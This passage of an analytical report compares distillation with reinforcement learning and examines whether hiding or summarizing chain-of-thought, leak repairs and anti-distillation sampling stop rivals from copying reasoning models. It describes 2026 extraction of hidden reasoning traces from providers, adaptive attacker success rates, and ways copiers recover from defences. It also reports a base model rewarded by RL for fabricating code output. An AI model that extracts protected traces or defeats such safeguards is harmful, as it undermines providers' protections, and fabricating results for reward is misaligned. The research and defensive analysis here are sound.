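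Answer length probably affected the comparison too. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens and always took the model's most probable next token. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens and warned that taking the most probable token makes models with long reasoning repeat themselves. The shorter limit and this way of choosing tokens are both harder on a student that has learned R1's long reasoning. The distilled 32B model scored 94.3% on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests but 90.2% in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. That drop of about 4 points is larger than the 1.4 points by which it trailed the DAPO model in the latter tests.

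The same limit may explain why the 7B student scored only 54.4% when Javaheri and colleagues replaced its teacher with Qwen3-14B, a newer model that reasons at length. With no training, the student scored 70.0%. After training with the new teacher, it still scored 83.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 41.5% on the harder Minerva test, where a student that reasons at length would be most likely to reach the limit. The researchers don't test this explanation against the alternative that the teacher was too advanced.

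None of these comparisons ran both methods on the same questions with long answers and AIME-level tests. My reading would be different if one had.

 

Both studies fit a pattern in which RL works as well as or better than training on a strong teacher's traces when the base model already solves the problems fairly often, but far worse when it almost never solves them.

### What imitation spreads and what RL concentrates

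The reason lies in how each method punishes a mismatch. Write $q(y)$ for the probability that the teacher produces a complete solution $y$, and $p_\theta(y)$ for the student's. Up to a constant, distillation pushes down

$$D(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

which becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. The student therefore has to cover all of the teacher's habits, or modes, and researchers call the loss mode-covering.

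Javaheri and colleagues prove a matching result for RL with an entropy bonus, an extra reward of weight $\beta$ for keeping answers varied. This training reduces the same quantity with the two distributions swapped, $D(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$. Here $p^*$ is a hypothetical near-perfect teacher whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, with $r = 1$ for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. This version, called mode-seeking, penalizes the student for writing things that $p^*$ would not write, but hardly at all for leaving out some correct solutions.

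The square-root equation from earlier makes the difference concrete. With $a = 3$, a solver can find the four candidate roots and test each one. It can also notice before squaring that $x$ must lie between 0 and $\sqrt{3}$, which leaves only 1. Suppose that a near-perfect teacher uses each method about half the time and does neither in 0.1% of its solutions, and compare two invented students:

| | Tests the roots | Bounds $x$ first | Does neither | Mode-covering loss | Mode-seeking loss |
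|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out student | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Concentrated student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The spread-out student does better under the mode-covering loss, although it gets the equation wrong 20% of the time. The mode-seeking loss favours the concentrated student, which is right 99% of the time but almost never uses one of the two methods.

Suppose both students take a test in which either method solves nine problems out of ten, but only bounding solves the tenth. The concentrated student has the higher pass@1, 89% against 76%. With eight attempts per problem, however, the spread-out student solves 99.8% and the concentrated student 91%, because the concentrated student almost never tries bounding.

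Javaheri and colleagues found this crossing in real models when they sampled 256 answers per question from versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2B. RL gave the higher pass@1, while distillation gave the higher pass@k at large $k$. They reasonably call their explanation of the pass@k result speculative, since ordinary GRPO has no entropy bonus. Without that bonus, two correct methods earn the same reward, so which one survives depends largely on which the model already favoured.

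Several other groups report the same split:

- *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes RL on a 1.5B and a 3B Qwen model. Accuracy rose a lot, but pass@256 stayed flat or fell slightly.
- *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) separates problems that the untrained model could solve within 16 attempts from those it could not. Most of the progress from RL came from turning the former into problems the model solves at the first attempt.
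- *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), on a small Microsoft model, reports that distillation raised pass@k substantially and that RL afterwards added about 7 points on average.

The best-known paper on this subject, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), goes further and concludes that the base model limits what RL can achieve, while distillation brings in new reasoning patterns. Its comparison of the two methods rests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model in the table above that did better with distillation. Investigating why, Javaheri and colleagues found that this base model often writes Python code and then makes up the code's output, which is often right. RL rewarded the habit because it produced correct answers, whereas distillation removed it because the teacher never did it. This illustrates well how RL concentrates on whatever already works, but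 Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor model from which to generalise about the size of the effect.

High-$k$ scores on AIME also need careful interpretation because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

For a copier, the two effects are complementary. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 96% of its groups, and those groups are useless for RL. If traces raise the success rate to just 5%, that share falls to the 66% calculated earlier, so useful groups become more than eight times as common. RL can then train the model to solve the problem reliably.

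However, how much a student learns from traces depends on what they contain. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of search. In this model, a student that sees only flawless solutions searches inefficiently, while one that imitates the traces of a fully RL-trained model matches that model's efficiency up to a constant factor. This supports the idea that traces that include wrong turns can pass on something learned through RL, though the proof covers only the simplified setting.

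### How many traces, and for which students

Lu gives the clearest figures on quantity. Fine-tuning the Qwen3 8B base model on 400,000 prompts, with answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Lu extrapolates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, which implies a little over 4 points per doubling, but says the trend might stall.

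Easier goals can require much less training data. In one of the checks by Javaheri and colleagues, traces on only 1,000 questions brought Qwen2.5-7B to 79.6%, almost the same as the 80.1% from their usual set. The same 1,000 questions did not help the 0.5B model, which scored 35.6% on GSM8K before training and 35.0% afterwards. A plausible explanation is that the larger model already had most of the skill and needed only a few examples to bring it out.

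*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models of up to 3B parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers. They learned more from shorter, simpler reasoning, and more still from a mixture of long and short traces. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5B parameters, is a partial counterexample, because it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek did not try shorter traces on the same student, so the model might have done even better with them.

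*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the capacity gap exists but questions whether the usual tests show how much it matters in practice. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) proposes to narrow the gap by adapting the teacher to the student before distillation, which a copier can't do to a model that runs on a rival's servers. The gap is unlikely to protect a leading lab from a serious competitor, because the labs accused of distillation train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, far larger than the models in which researchers see the gap most clearly.

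### Letting the teacher mark the student's own work

On-policy distillation combines features of both methods. The student writes its own solution, as in RL, and the teacher then computes how probable it finds each token that the student wrote. In Lu's version, the advantage of a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after squaring, the student writes "So" with a probability of 80%, where the teacher would have written it with a probability of 1%. That token gets a score of $\ln(0.01/0.80) \approx -4.4$. The wrong final answer, 0, gets almost no penalty, because the teacher would probably write 0 too after "So the sum is". The correction therefore applies to the step that went wrong, while GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same score.

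A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.3 bits when the model succeeds 5% of the time. The teacher's probabilities give a separate signal at every token. The savings are accordingly large. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods on a small model that had already gone through ordinary distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024:

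| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

RL left the model's pass@64 unchanged, while on-policy distillation raised it. Lu then tried the method on the 8B model that had reached 60%, and it got to 70% in about 150 steps. He estimates that fine-tuning on 2 million prompts would have taken 9 times as much computation if the teacher's traces already existed, and 30 times as much if they had to be generated.

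In another experiment, Lu trained a model by RL and used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of its base model. The copy caught up in under 10 steps, while RL had needed 70. He also repeated the distillation with a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 solutions to it and still came close to the teacher's AIME score. The choice of problems hardly mattered when the teacher's probabilities were available.

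These figures exclude the RL that produced the teacher, so they show how few resources a lab needs to pass on an ability the teacher already has. Alibaba used the method to pass abilities from its own flagship models to its smaller ones.

A copier can't use this method on a closed rival, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's own text. The copier could ask the rival's model to grade or rewrite the student's attempts in words, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude when it asked for scores against a rubric, but this is a much coarser signal. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes an extension meant to push students past their teachers. An optional correction in that extension also requires the teacher's parameters from before RL, which a closed lab is even less likely to release. A copier can still use the method with a downloadable teacher, or distill a rival's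 text into its own largest model and then use that model to teach smaller ones.

### Software tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Studies of agents, models that use tools over many steps, have found gains from both routes but include no fair comparison of the two.

*TRACE* (2026) identifies the skills an agent lacks and uses RL to train it in environments built to practice them. After training, its agent solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, which was 15 points more than before. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses distillation instead, with a teacher that prepares worked examples using privileged information, such as the known repair. This method scored up to 10.8 points higher on the same test than other distillation methods. A weaker teacher produced gains within 0.2 points of those from a stronger one, so most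 of the benefit seems to have come from the privileged information, which a copier with only the rival's text would not have.

The two gains can't be compared, because one is measured against an untrained agent and the other against rival training methods. *SWE-growth* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by using the same 30B student for distillation, for fine-tuning followed by RL, and for RL on tasks the model sets itself. But the training tasks still differed. The distilled student learned from 6,805 tasks in one pair of collections, while the student with fine-tuning and RL used 5,867 problems and then 2,194 more from another pair. Developers use both methods. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines on-policy distillation with RL in working software environments, where the model makes 64 attempts at each of 16 problems per batch.

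### Is imitation capped by the teacher?

People often say that a student can't surpass the teacher it imitates, because the distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Perfect training therefore produces a copy. They say RL has no such limit because its reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

The cleanest test of the cap is a side experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, in which the student was a 7B base model and the teacher was the same model after RL, so the two did not differ in size or architecture. The base model scored 70.0%, the teacher 82.2% and the student 80.4%, so imitation gave the student about 85% of the teacher's gain from RL. DeepSeek's distilled models also scored below their teacher, with the best reaching 72.6% on AIME 2024 compared with 79.8% for R1.

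The cap isn't strict, though. A copier with a grader can discard the teacher's failures and train on a set better than the teacher's average attempt. Students also sometimes outscore their teachers on particular tests. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the distilled model Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 89.5% on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, while the two larger models Alibaba used as teachers score 88.8% and 80.3%. On AIME 2024, the student scores below both. The cap also rises when the teacher improves. Lu cites an 8B model distilled from a later version of R1 that scores 86%, more than the original R1.

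The second half of the claim is weaker. RL isn't limited by a teacher, but it needs the model to succeed sometimes, and DeepSeek's failures with 7B and 16B models show how restrictive that requirement can be. How far RL can go beyond the base model is still in dispute. A model that fails to solve a problem in 256 attempts may still have a success rate of one in a thousand, which is enough for a long RL run to find those successes and make them more frequent.

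Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model first on reasoning examples from QwQ-32B, which scores 79.5% on AIME 2024, and then with RL. After a deliberately short round of imitation, the new model scored 70.1%, below its teacher. Then 170 steps of RL on 3,995 problems raised its score to 85.1%. The new model was also about seven times the size of its teacher, so RL doesn't account for all of its success, but the teacher's score clearly did not limit the final result. To repeat this with a rival's traces, a copier would need a strong base model of its own and a few thousand hard problems whose answers a program can check.

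## Does hiding or summarizing the chain of thought stop a rival from learning from it?

A copier can't train on text that it never receives, so the most direct defence against distillation is to withhold the chain of thought. OpenAI has done this since it announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, when it said that customers would see a model-written summary instead. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the raw chain of thought. OpenAI argued that monitoring depends on the model writing freely, so it did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It also did not want to show customers a chain of thought without that training.

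Anthropic and Google now return summaries too. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) give another reason to hide the trace in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*: it can reveal confidential instructions, safety policies or private information. But the competitive reason has become more prominent. OpenAI writes in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) that traces are especially valuable for training another model because they can contain information missing from the final answer. It also argues that copying poses a safety risk, because a copier could acquire a model's skill at attacking software without the safeguards that restrict its use.

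A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so some services that withhold the trace send the customer a full copy, encrypted so the customer can't read it. Tom's Hardware explains that the customer's software sends the encrypted block back with each request, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

### What a summary leaves out

The square-root equation from earlier, with $a = 3$, shows how much of the reasoning can survive. A service might return something like this (both texts are invented):

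- **Summary:** I squared twice to remove the square roots, then checked the candidates against the original equation.
- **Answer:** Squaring gives $x^4 - 6x^2 - x + 6 = 0$, with real roots 1, −2, 2.30 and −1.30. Only $x = 1$ satisfies the original equation, so the sum is 1.

The hidden trace might begin with a mistake. The model adds the four roots and writes 0, then writes that a square root can't be negative and goes back to substitute each root. For $x = -1.30$, the left side is $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{1.70}} \approx 1.30$, which has the right size but the wrong sign. For $x = 2.30$, it is about 0.83.

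Any competent mathematics model could write out those substitutions from the summary and the answer, since they are plain arithmetic. But the summary and answer don't show that the first attempt ended on 0 or why the original model reconsidered it, so the other model would have to invent those details. They may be the most useful part. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security company Xint considers raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers because it shows abandoned approaches and corrections.

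Real summaries can be longer than the invented one. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had a median length of 592 tokens. The hidden traces were typically about 4.2 times as long, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Someone who collects these summaries therefore gets about a quarter as much text as the full traces contain, along with the complete answers.

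### OpenAI's test of the exact trace

In an internal study, OpenAI tested how much more cybersecurity skill a student model acquires when it has the teacher's exact traces. The baseline was to train on what customers normally see, which is the final responses, the reasoning summaries and the record of the teacher's tool use. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model.

The teacher performed harmless coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI tested whether a student that learned from them would also acquire skills useful for attacks. It compared the students after supervised fine-tuning and again after a light round of RL, at several inference budgets (limits on how much computation a model may spend on its answers).

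After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces generally did better. Published accounts of what happened after RL differ:

- O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that the student with exact traces did better after both stages, and doesn't mention inference budgets.
- Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a news-agency report, has the advantage persisting "at higher inference budgets".
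- OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, from a Spanish news site, has the student with exact traces leading only at the largest budget tested, and the other student winning at smaller ones.

All three accounts are consistent with a lead for exact traces at the largest budget. They would agree if O'Shei left out the budgets and Asianet Newsable left out the smaller ones. OKdiario's account is probably the fullest, because it is the most specific and the least favorable to OpenAI's case for secrecy, but it is a secondary report and the only one of the three that mentions the reversal at smaller budgets. None of the accounts gives the size of the differences, so the lead at the largest budget could be large or little more than noise.

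This kind of reversal would make sense if students copy the length of the text they train on. A student trained on exact traces will tend to write long solutions with many checks, which a tight budget can cut off before the answer. A student trained on summaries and final responses reaches its answer sooner. With a generous budget, the longer solutions can finish, and the extra checks can improve accuracy.

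According to OKdiario, OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may still limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This is reasonable for a copier that plans to run its model at length on difficult targets. It is much less convincing for a copier that wants a cheap model for short tasks, because OKdiario's account implies that the exact traces would leave it worse off. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting, and no outside group has repeated the study.

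### Traces written by someone else

OpenAI's baseline was the visible material, but a copier can also process it before training on it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a detailed trace from a question, its final answer and the reasoning summary, if the service provides one. The trace doesn't have to match the hidden one, as long as a student model can learn from it.

Zhang and colleagues first checked how similar the invented traces were to real ones, using R1 as the target because its traces are visible. In the realistic case, where the model writing the traces had learned only from a weak reasoning model, its traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for R1's own. They also measured token overlap with an F1 score, which combines the share of the invented trace's tokens that appear in the real one with the share of the real trace's tokens that appear in the invented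 one. The score was 52.8 out of 100 with summaries and 49.0 without.

This measure is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right. "So the sum is 0" and "So the sum is 1" share four of their five words and would score 80, although only one is correct. A model with no special training for the task already scored 35.4 when asked to write a trace from the same material, so much of the 52.8 probably comes from words that any solution to the problem would use.

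If the summary adds only about 4 points, a provider that stopped showing summaries would still give a rival most of what it needs, because the final answer often contains a full solution. Zhang and colleagues caution that the overlap scores understate what the summaries contribute, since the summaries also make the individual steps more coherent and more often correct.

How well students do after training matters more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on traces written from GPT-5.4 mini's visible outputs. The model that wrote these traces had learned to do so from a distilled version of R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters. A student trained on that small model's own traces scored 19.7%. The 12-point difference is good evidence that the first student learned something from GPT-5.4 mini's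 visible outputs that it couldn't have learned from the small model.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on the invented traces, against 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's unaltered summaries and answers. Before any of this training, Meta had reported a score of about 52% for the model on the larger collection from which MATH500 comes. The test conditions differed somewhat, but this suggests that the 36-point gap arose mostly because the raw summaries and answers harmed the model and the invented traces avoided that harm. The Qwen student also fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on MATH500 when it trained on answers alone. In the Llama experiment, the model that wrote the traces had also learned from R1, which may explain part of the result.

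In both cases, a model's raw visible outputs can be bad training data. For example, a student that imitates summaries may learn to say it will check the roots of an equation without working through the check. But a copier can improve the visible text before training on it, so hiding the chain of thought can be a weaker defence than it looks.

In some cases, students learned more from the invented traces than from the real ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that real traces contain dead ends, while the invented ones mostly go straight from the question to the answer. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that small models benefit from shorter, simpler reasoning, but the result may not hold for the large models that a serious competitor would train.

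### What remains of the gap after RL

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a competent copier will then use RL, which can make occasional successes reliable.

The researchers had the full traces of the teacher, a Qwen2.5-14B model trained by RL. They summarized these traces, describing each step and its key result but leaving out the full derivations. A 3B model with no RL training of its own wrote new traces from the summaries and answers. The researchers compared three copies of the base model Llama-3.2-3B. One learned from the teacher's full traces before RL, another learned from the reconstructed traces before RL, and the third went straight to RL.

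After fine-tuning, the copy trained on reconstructed traces did worse than the copy trained on full traces. After RL, the two scored almost the same on the two harder mathematics tests, MATH500 and Minerva. Both did clearly better than the copy trained with RL alone, so the gap did not close simply because RL brought every copy to the same level. Evidently, the reconstructed traces had helped about as much as the full ones once RL was added.

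Javaheri and colleagues then ran the experiment on commercial services, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini Flash 3.6. They had also obtained the full hidden traces for the Claude and GPT models, so they could compare the reconstructed traces with the originals. The students again ended up at similar levels after RL. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini, so they only infer that the result would be the same for that model.

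This is the most direct evidence that summaries fail as a defence, because the providers wrote the summaries themselves, each in its own style. Claude's were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest. Writing out the traces also adds far less computation for the copier than the RL that follows.

Three features of the experiments could make the gap look smaller than it would be for a leading lab:

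- The students had 3 billion parameters at most, and models of that size often fail to benefit from long traces. A larger student might get more out of the exact text.
- The main comparison leaves out GSM8K, the test of easier word problems, on which students with reconstructed traces sometimes forgot more than students with full ones. Javaheri and colleagues reason that copiers mostly want help with hard problems. That is fair, but the near-tie doesn't extend to everything they measured.
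- All the tasks were in mathematics, where a written answer usually shows most of the steps and a program can check the result.

Javaheri and colleagues expect the same outcome for agents, with good reason. When an agent repairs a software bug, it runs tests, reads the errors and tries again, and the customer normally sees all of this. The record of the agent's actions therefore includes many of the dead ends that a summary of mathematical reasoning would omit, although it may not include the reasons for choosing the next action. OpenAI's study used this kind of material but did not clearly produce the same result.

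### Whether the studies disagree

The studies differ in subject, in what they did with the visible material and in whether they used RL:

| | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues | Javaheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tested | Cybersecurity | Mathematics, science, coding | Mathematics |
| Alternative to exact traces | Responses, summaries and tool use | Traces written from answers, with or without summaries | Traces written from summaries and answers |
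| After fine-tuning | Exact traces generally ahead | Reconstructed traces sometimes ahead of exact ones | Exact traces ahead |
| After RL | Exact traces ahead at the largest budget; behind at smaller ones, in OKdiario's account | No RL | Nearly level |

OpenAI agrees with Javaheri and colleagues that exact traces have an advantage after fine-tuning. If OKdiario's account is right, they also agree that RL removes much of that advantage. Exact traces still had a lead at OpenAI's largest budget, but Javaheri and colleagues did not find such a lead.

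The length allowed for answers could explain why Javaheri and colleagues found a near-tie in mathematics while OpenAI found a lead for exact traces. If Javaheri and colleagues kept the 2,048-token limit of their main experiments, which seems likely because they used the same setup throughout, they tested their students only at what OpenAI would call a small budget. A student that wrote at the length of R1's traces, about 6,100 tokens on average, would be cut off a third of the way through. OpenAI's lead for exact traces appeared when students had the largest token budget, so the mathematics experiments could easily have missed a similar one.

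Other explanations are possible. OpenAI gave its students only a light round of RL, and a longer one might have closed the remaining gap. Reconstructing full traces from the summaries might have closed it too. OpenAI doesn't mention doing this, and it describes its baseline as the content that users see. Neither change requires the original traces, so OpenAI's result may overstate how much hiding them protects a lab against a determined copier. The difference may instead come from the subject, if security work depends more on reasoning that appears in neither the answer nor the tool record.

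An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of one large student model, one on exact traces and the other on reconstructed ones, and comparing them after a long RL run. It would test them at token budgets from a few thousand to the hundreds of thousands that agents can use. OpenAI could run this experiment far more easily than a university group because it has the exact traces.

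The evidence so far suggests that summarizing the chain of thought does little to stop a rival from learning ordinary mathematical reasoning from it. A summary may give some protection on hard tasks that require very long reasoning, where a leading lab's advantage is most valuable.

### The leaks of 2026 and the repairs

Reconstruction uses only what the service shows to every customer, so better encryption can't prevent it. Encryption protects the exact trace only if the rest of the service never reveals its contents. In mid-2026, researchers recovered hidden traces from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and Anthropic alleges that Moonshot recovered them from Claude. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators it caught did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

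The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that the researchers also looked for signs that rivals had trained on such traces. They gave several open-weight models (which anyone can download) the first few words of hidden traces from proprietary models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 in particular wrote continuations strikingly similar to the originals from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not show this similarity to Claude's reasoning.

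The contrast makes it less likely that all reasoning models phrase things alike. But the researchers say the test "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot could have trained on public text containing similar reasoning, or on traces someone else had collected. Even if it used the hidden traces, the reconstruction experiments suggest that it could have gained much of the same benefit from summaries.

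After the researchers reported their findings to the three providers in July, they could no longer repeat the same attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson described the company's changes as short-term mitigations. OpenAI's August repairs missed one feature of its service, and Xint found the gap that month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not report training a model on what it had recovered.

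OpenAI's September post, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, described further changes. The company closed a route by which someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents, added checks that hold back output that might expose a reasoning trace, and strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, tie hidden reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the service now discards earlier reasoning if the customer's software edits the conversation's history, switches to an older model, or changes the user account or organisation. OpenAI also trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts. Classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories,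 screen inputs and outputs, including text sent to outside tools.

OpenAI tested these defences with automated attackers that adapt to the system's responses. OKdiario reports that the attackers used six different models. The average success rates were:

| What the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
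| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If every attempt had the average chance of success, collecting 1,000 traces from earlier requests would have taken about 1,850 attempts against GPT-6 Astra and would now take 500,000. For reasoning from the current request, the number of attempts rises from about 4,400 to 111,000. A campaign of that size would be expensive and much easier to notice. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted in July would yield 32 traces at a success rate of 0.2%, compared with 8,640 at 54%. DeepSeek began R1's reasoning training with a few thousand examples, so a rival could find 8,640 traces useful and 32 negligible.

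But an average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every kind of attack works once in 500 attempts, or that one kind in 500 works every time. In the second case, a copier who found the working attack could use it repeatedly until OpenAI noticed, and the cost per trace would be almost as low as before. Only a breakdown by type of attack would show which is closer to the truth. The tests also cover only attacks that OpenAI's automated attackers could find, and Xint's discovery in August shows that outsiders can find a gap that a provider's own repairs missed.

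## What other protections can a lab put on its outputs, and what do they cost?

Even if nobody can recover the hidden trace, a copier still gets the answers, the summaries and the record of tool use. A provider can make this text less useful for training, look for groups of accounts that collect it in bulk, or refuse to write about certain subjects. All these measures also affect customers who aren't copying anything.

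### Making the text a worse teacher

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known way to alter the text, antidistillation sampling (ADS). ADS shifts the teacher's probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them. Since the provider doesn't know which student the copier will use, the provider substitutes a small model of its own, called the proxy.

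Ideally, the provider would take every possible next token, train the proxy on it for one step, and measure how much worse the proxy became at mathematics. This would be far too slow. But for a very small step, the change in the proxy's mathematics loss depends only on the inner product of two gradients, one for the mathematics loss and one for the token's log-probability. An inner product is the same in either order, so Savani and colleagues reverse the calculation. They push the proxy's parameters $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $g$ that makes it worse at mathematics, and the same distance in the opposite direction. They then measure how much likelier the worse copy is to write token $k$:

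$$\Delta(k) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(k) - \log p_{\theta - \epsilon g}(k)}{2\epsilon}$$

The provider makes the two copies once, and can then score the whole vocabulary at each position by running each copy once. Ignoring the temperature setting, ADS picks token $k$ with a probability proportional to $q(k)\,e^{\lambda \Delta(k)}$, where $q(k)$ is the teacher's own probability and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence.

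*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes product-of-experts (PoE), a method that takes less compute. It picks token $k$ with a probability proportional to $q(k)^{1-\gamma}\,s(k)^{\gamma}$, where $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $s(k)$ is the proxy's. A student learns most from tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability and the student a low one, so PoE suppresses those tokens. It needs no gradients and only one run of the proxy per position.

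In the square-root equation, suppose the teacher has just written the fourth-degree equation and would continue with "But" 70% of the time, "Check" 25% and "So" 5%. Let $\lambda\Delta$ be −0.5 for "But", 0 for "Check" and 1.5 for "So", and let $\gamma$ be 0.65. With these invented probabilities, the next word would be:

| Next word | Teacher alone | Proxy alone | ADS | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
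| But | 70% | 2% | 47% | 12% |
| Check | 25% | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| So | 5% | 80% | 25% | 53% |

Both methods hide the useful habit from the student by making the teacher less likely to use it. The teacher continues from whatever word it has written, so it also becomes more likely to end with "So the sum is 0".

Trace rewriting avoids this by changing the trace only after the teacher has finished it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second model to do the rewriting. They find a good instruction for the rewriter by trial and error. One model proposes instructions, small students train on the rewritten traces, and the students' scores guide the next proposals.

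### The reported effects

Savani and colleagues used a 7B model distilled from R1 as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. On the GSM8K school word problems, ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy by 4 points and the student's from 52% to as low as 40%. When the teacher's choices were instead made more random, with the same loss of teacher accuracy, the student stayed at about 52%.

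Trace rewriting had a much larger effect in tests by Ma and colleagues, who used the same teacher. On GSM8K, the Llama student's score fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, and a 1.5B Qwen student's fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. The teacher's score rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. A leading lab shouldn't expect the same gain for its best model, because it has no stronger model to correct it. The rewriter in these tests, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the 7B teacher.

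The fall in the students' scores also has a simple explanation, which is that the rewriting removed most of the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2. In a separate test, they trained the same Llama model on questions and answers alone, and it reached only 3.4%, which is not far from 8.6%.

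So this version of trace rewriting is closer to withholding the reasoning than to disguising it. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the rewritten traces, or giving more weight to their key steps, made the students even worse. Neither method can restore missing steps. A copier could have another model write new reasoning, as in the reconstruction experiments on summaries, but a bare number gives it much less to work from than a full written answer.

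### Copiers who choose what to train on

These tests assume that the copier trains on everything it receives, with equal weight. Allouah and colleagues compared this passive student with an adaptive one, which gives more weight to the examples that help it most. On GSM8K, they found:

| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
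| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. The adaptive student scored lower under PoE, but with three runs each and standard errors above 1 point, the difference is too small to rank the methods. PoE is clearly cheaper, though. On MATH, both methods held the passive student to 9%, and the adaptive student recovered to 13%, compared with 15% without a defence.

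The adaptive student only reweighted text it already had, so a copier with more options could do better. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that tidying the collected text recovered much of what ADS took away. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings tested.

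A provider can't easily forbid those extra queries. Libon and colleagues point out that honest customers who get bad answers will also ask again, and that a copier would need only slightly more attempts than they do. The customer is probably worse off than this comparison suggests. A copier can collect answers to problems it already knows how to grade and discard the wrong ones, whereas a customer often asks because they don't know the answer.

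### What RL leaves of the defence

Javaheri and colleagues tested ADS against a copier that adds RL after distillation. They set the defence at strengths that cost the teacher 10%, 30% and 86% of its original accuracy. The students' average scores on three mathematics tests were:

| Traces used | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | After RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | After RL |
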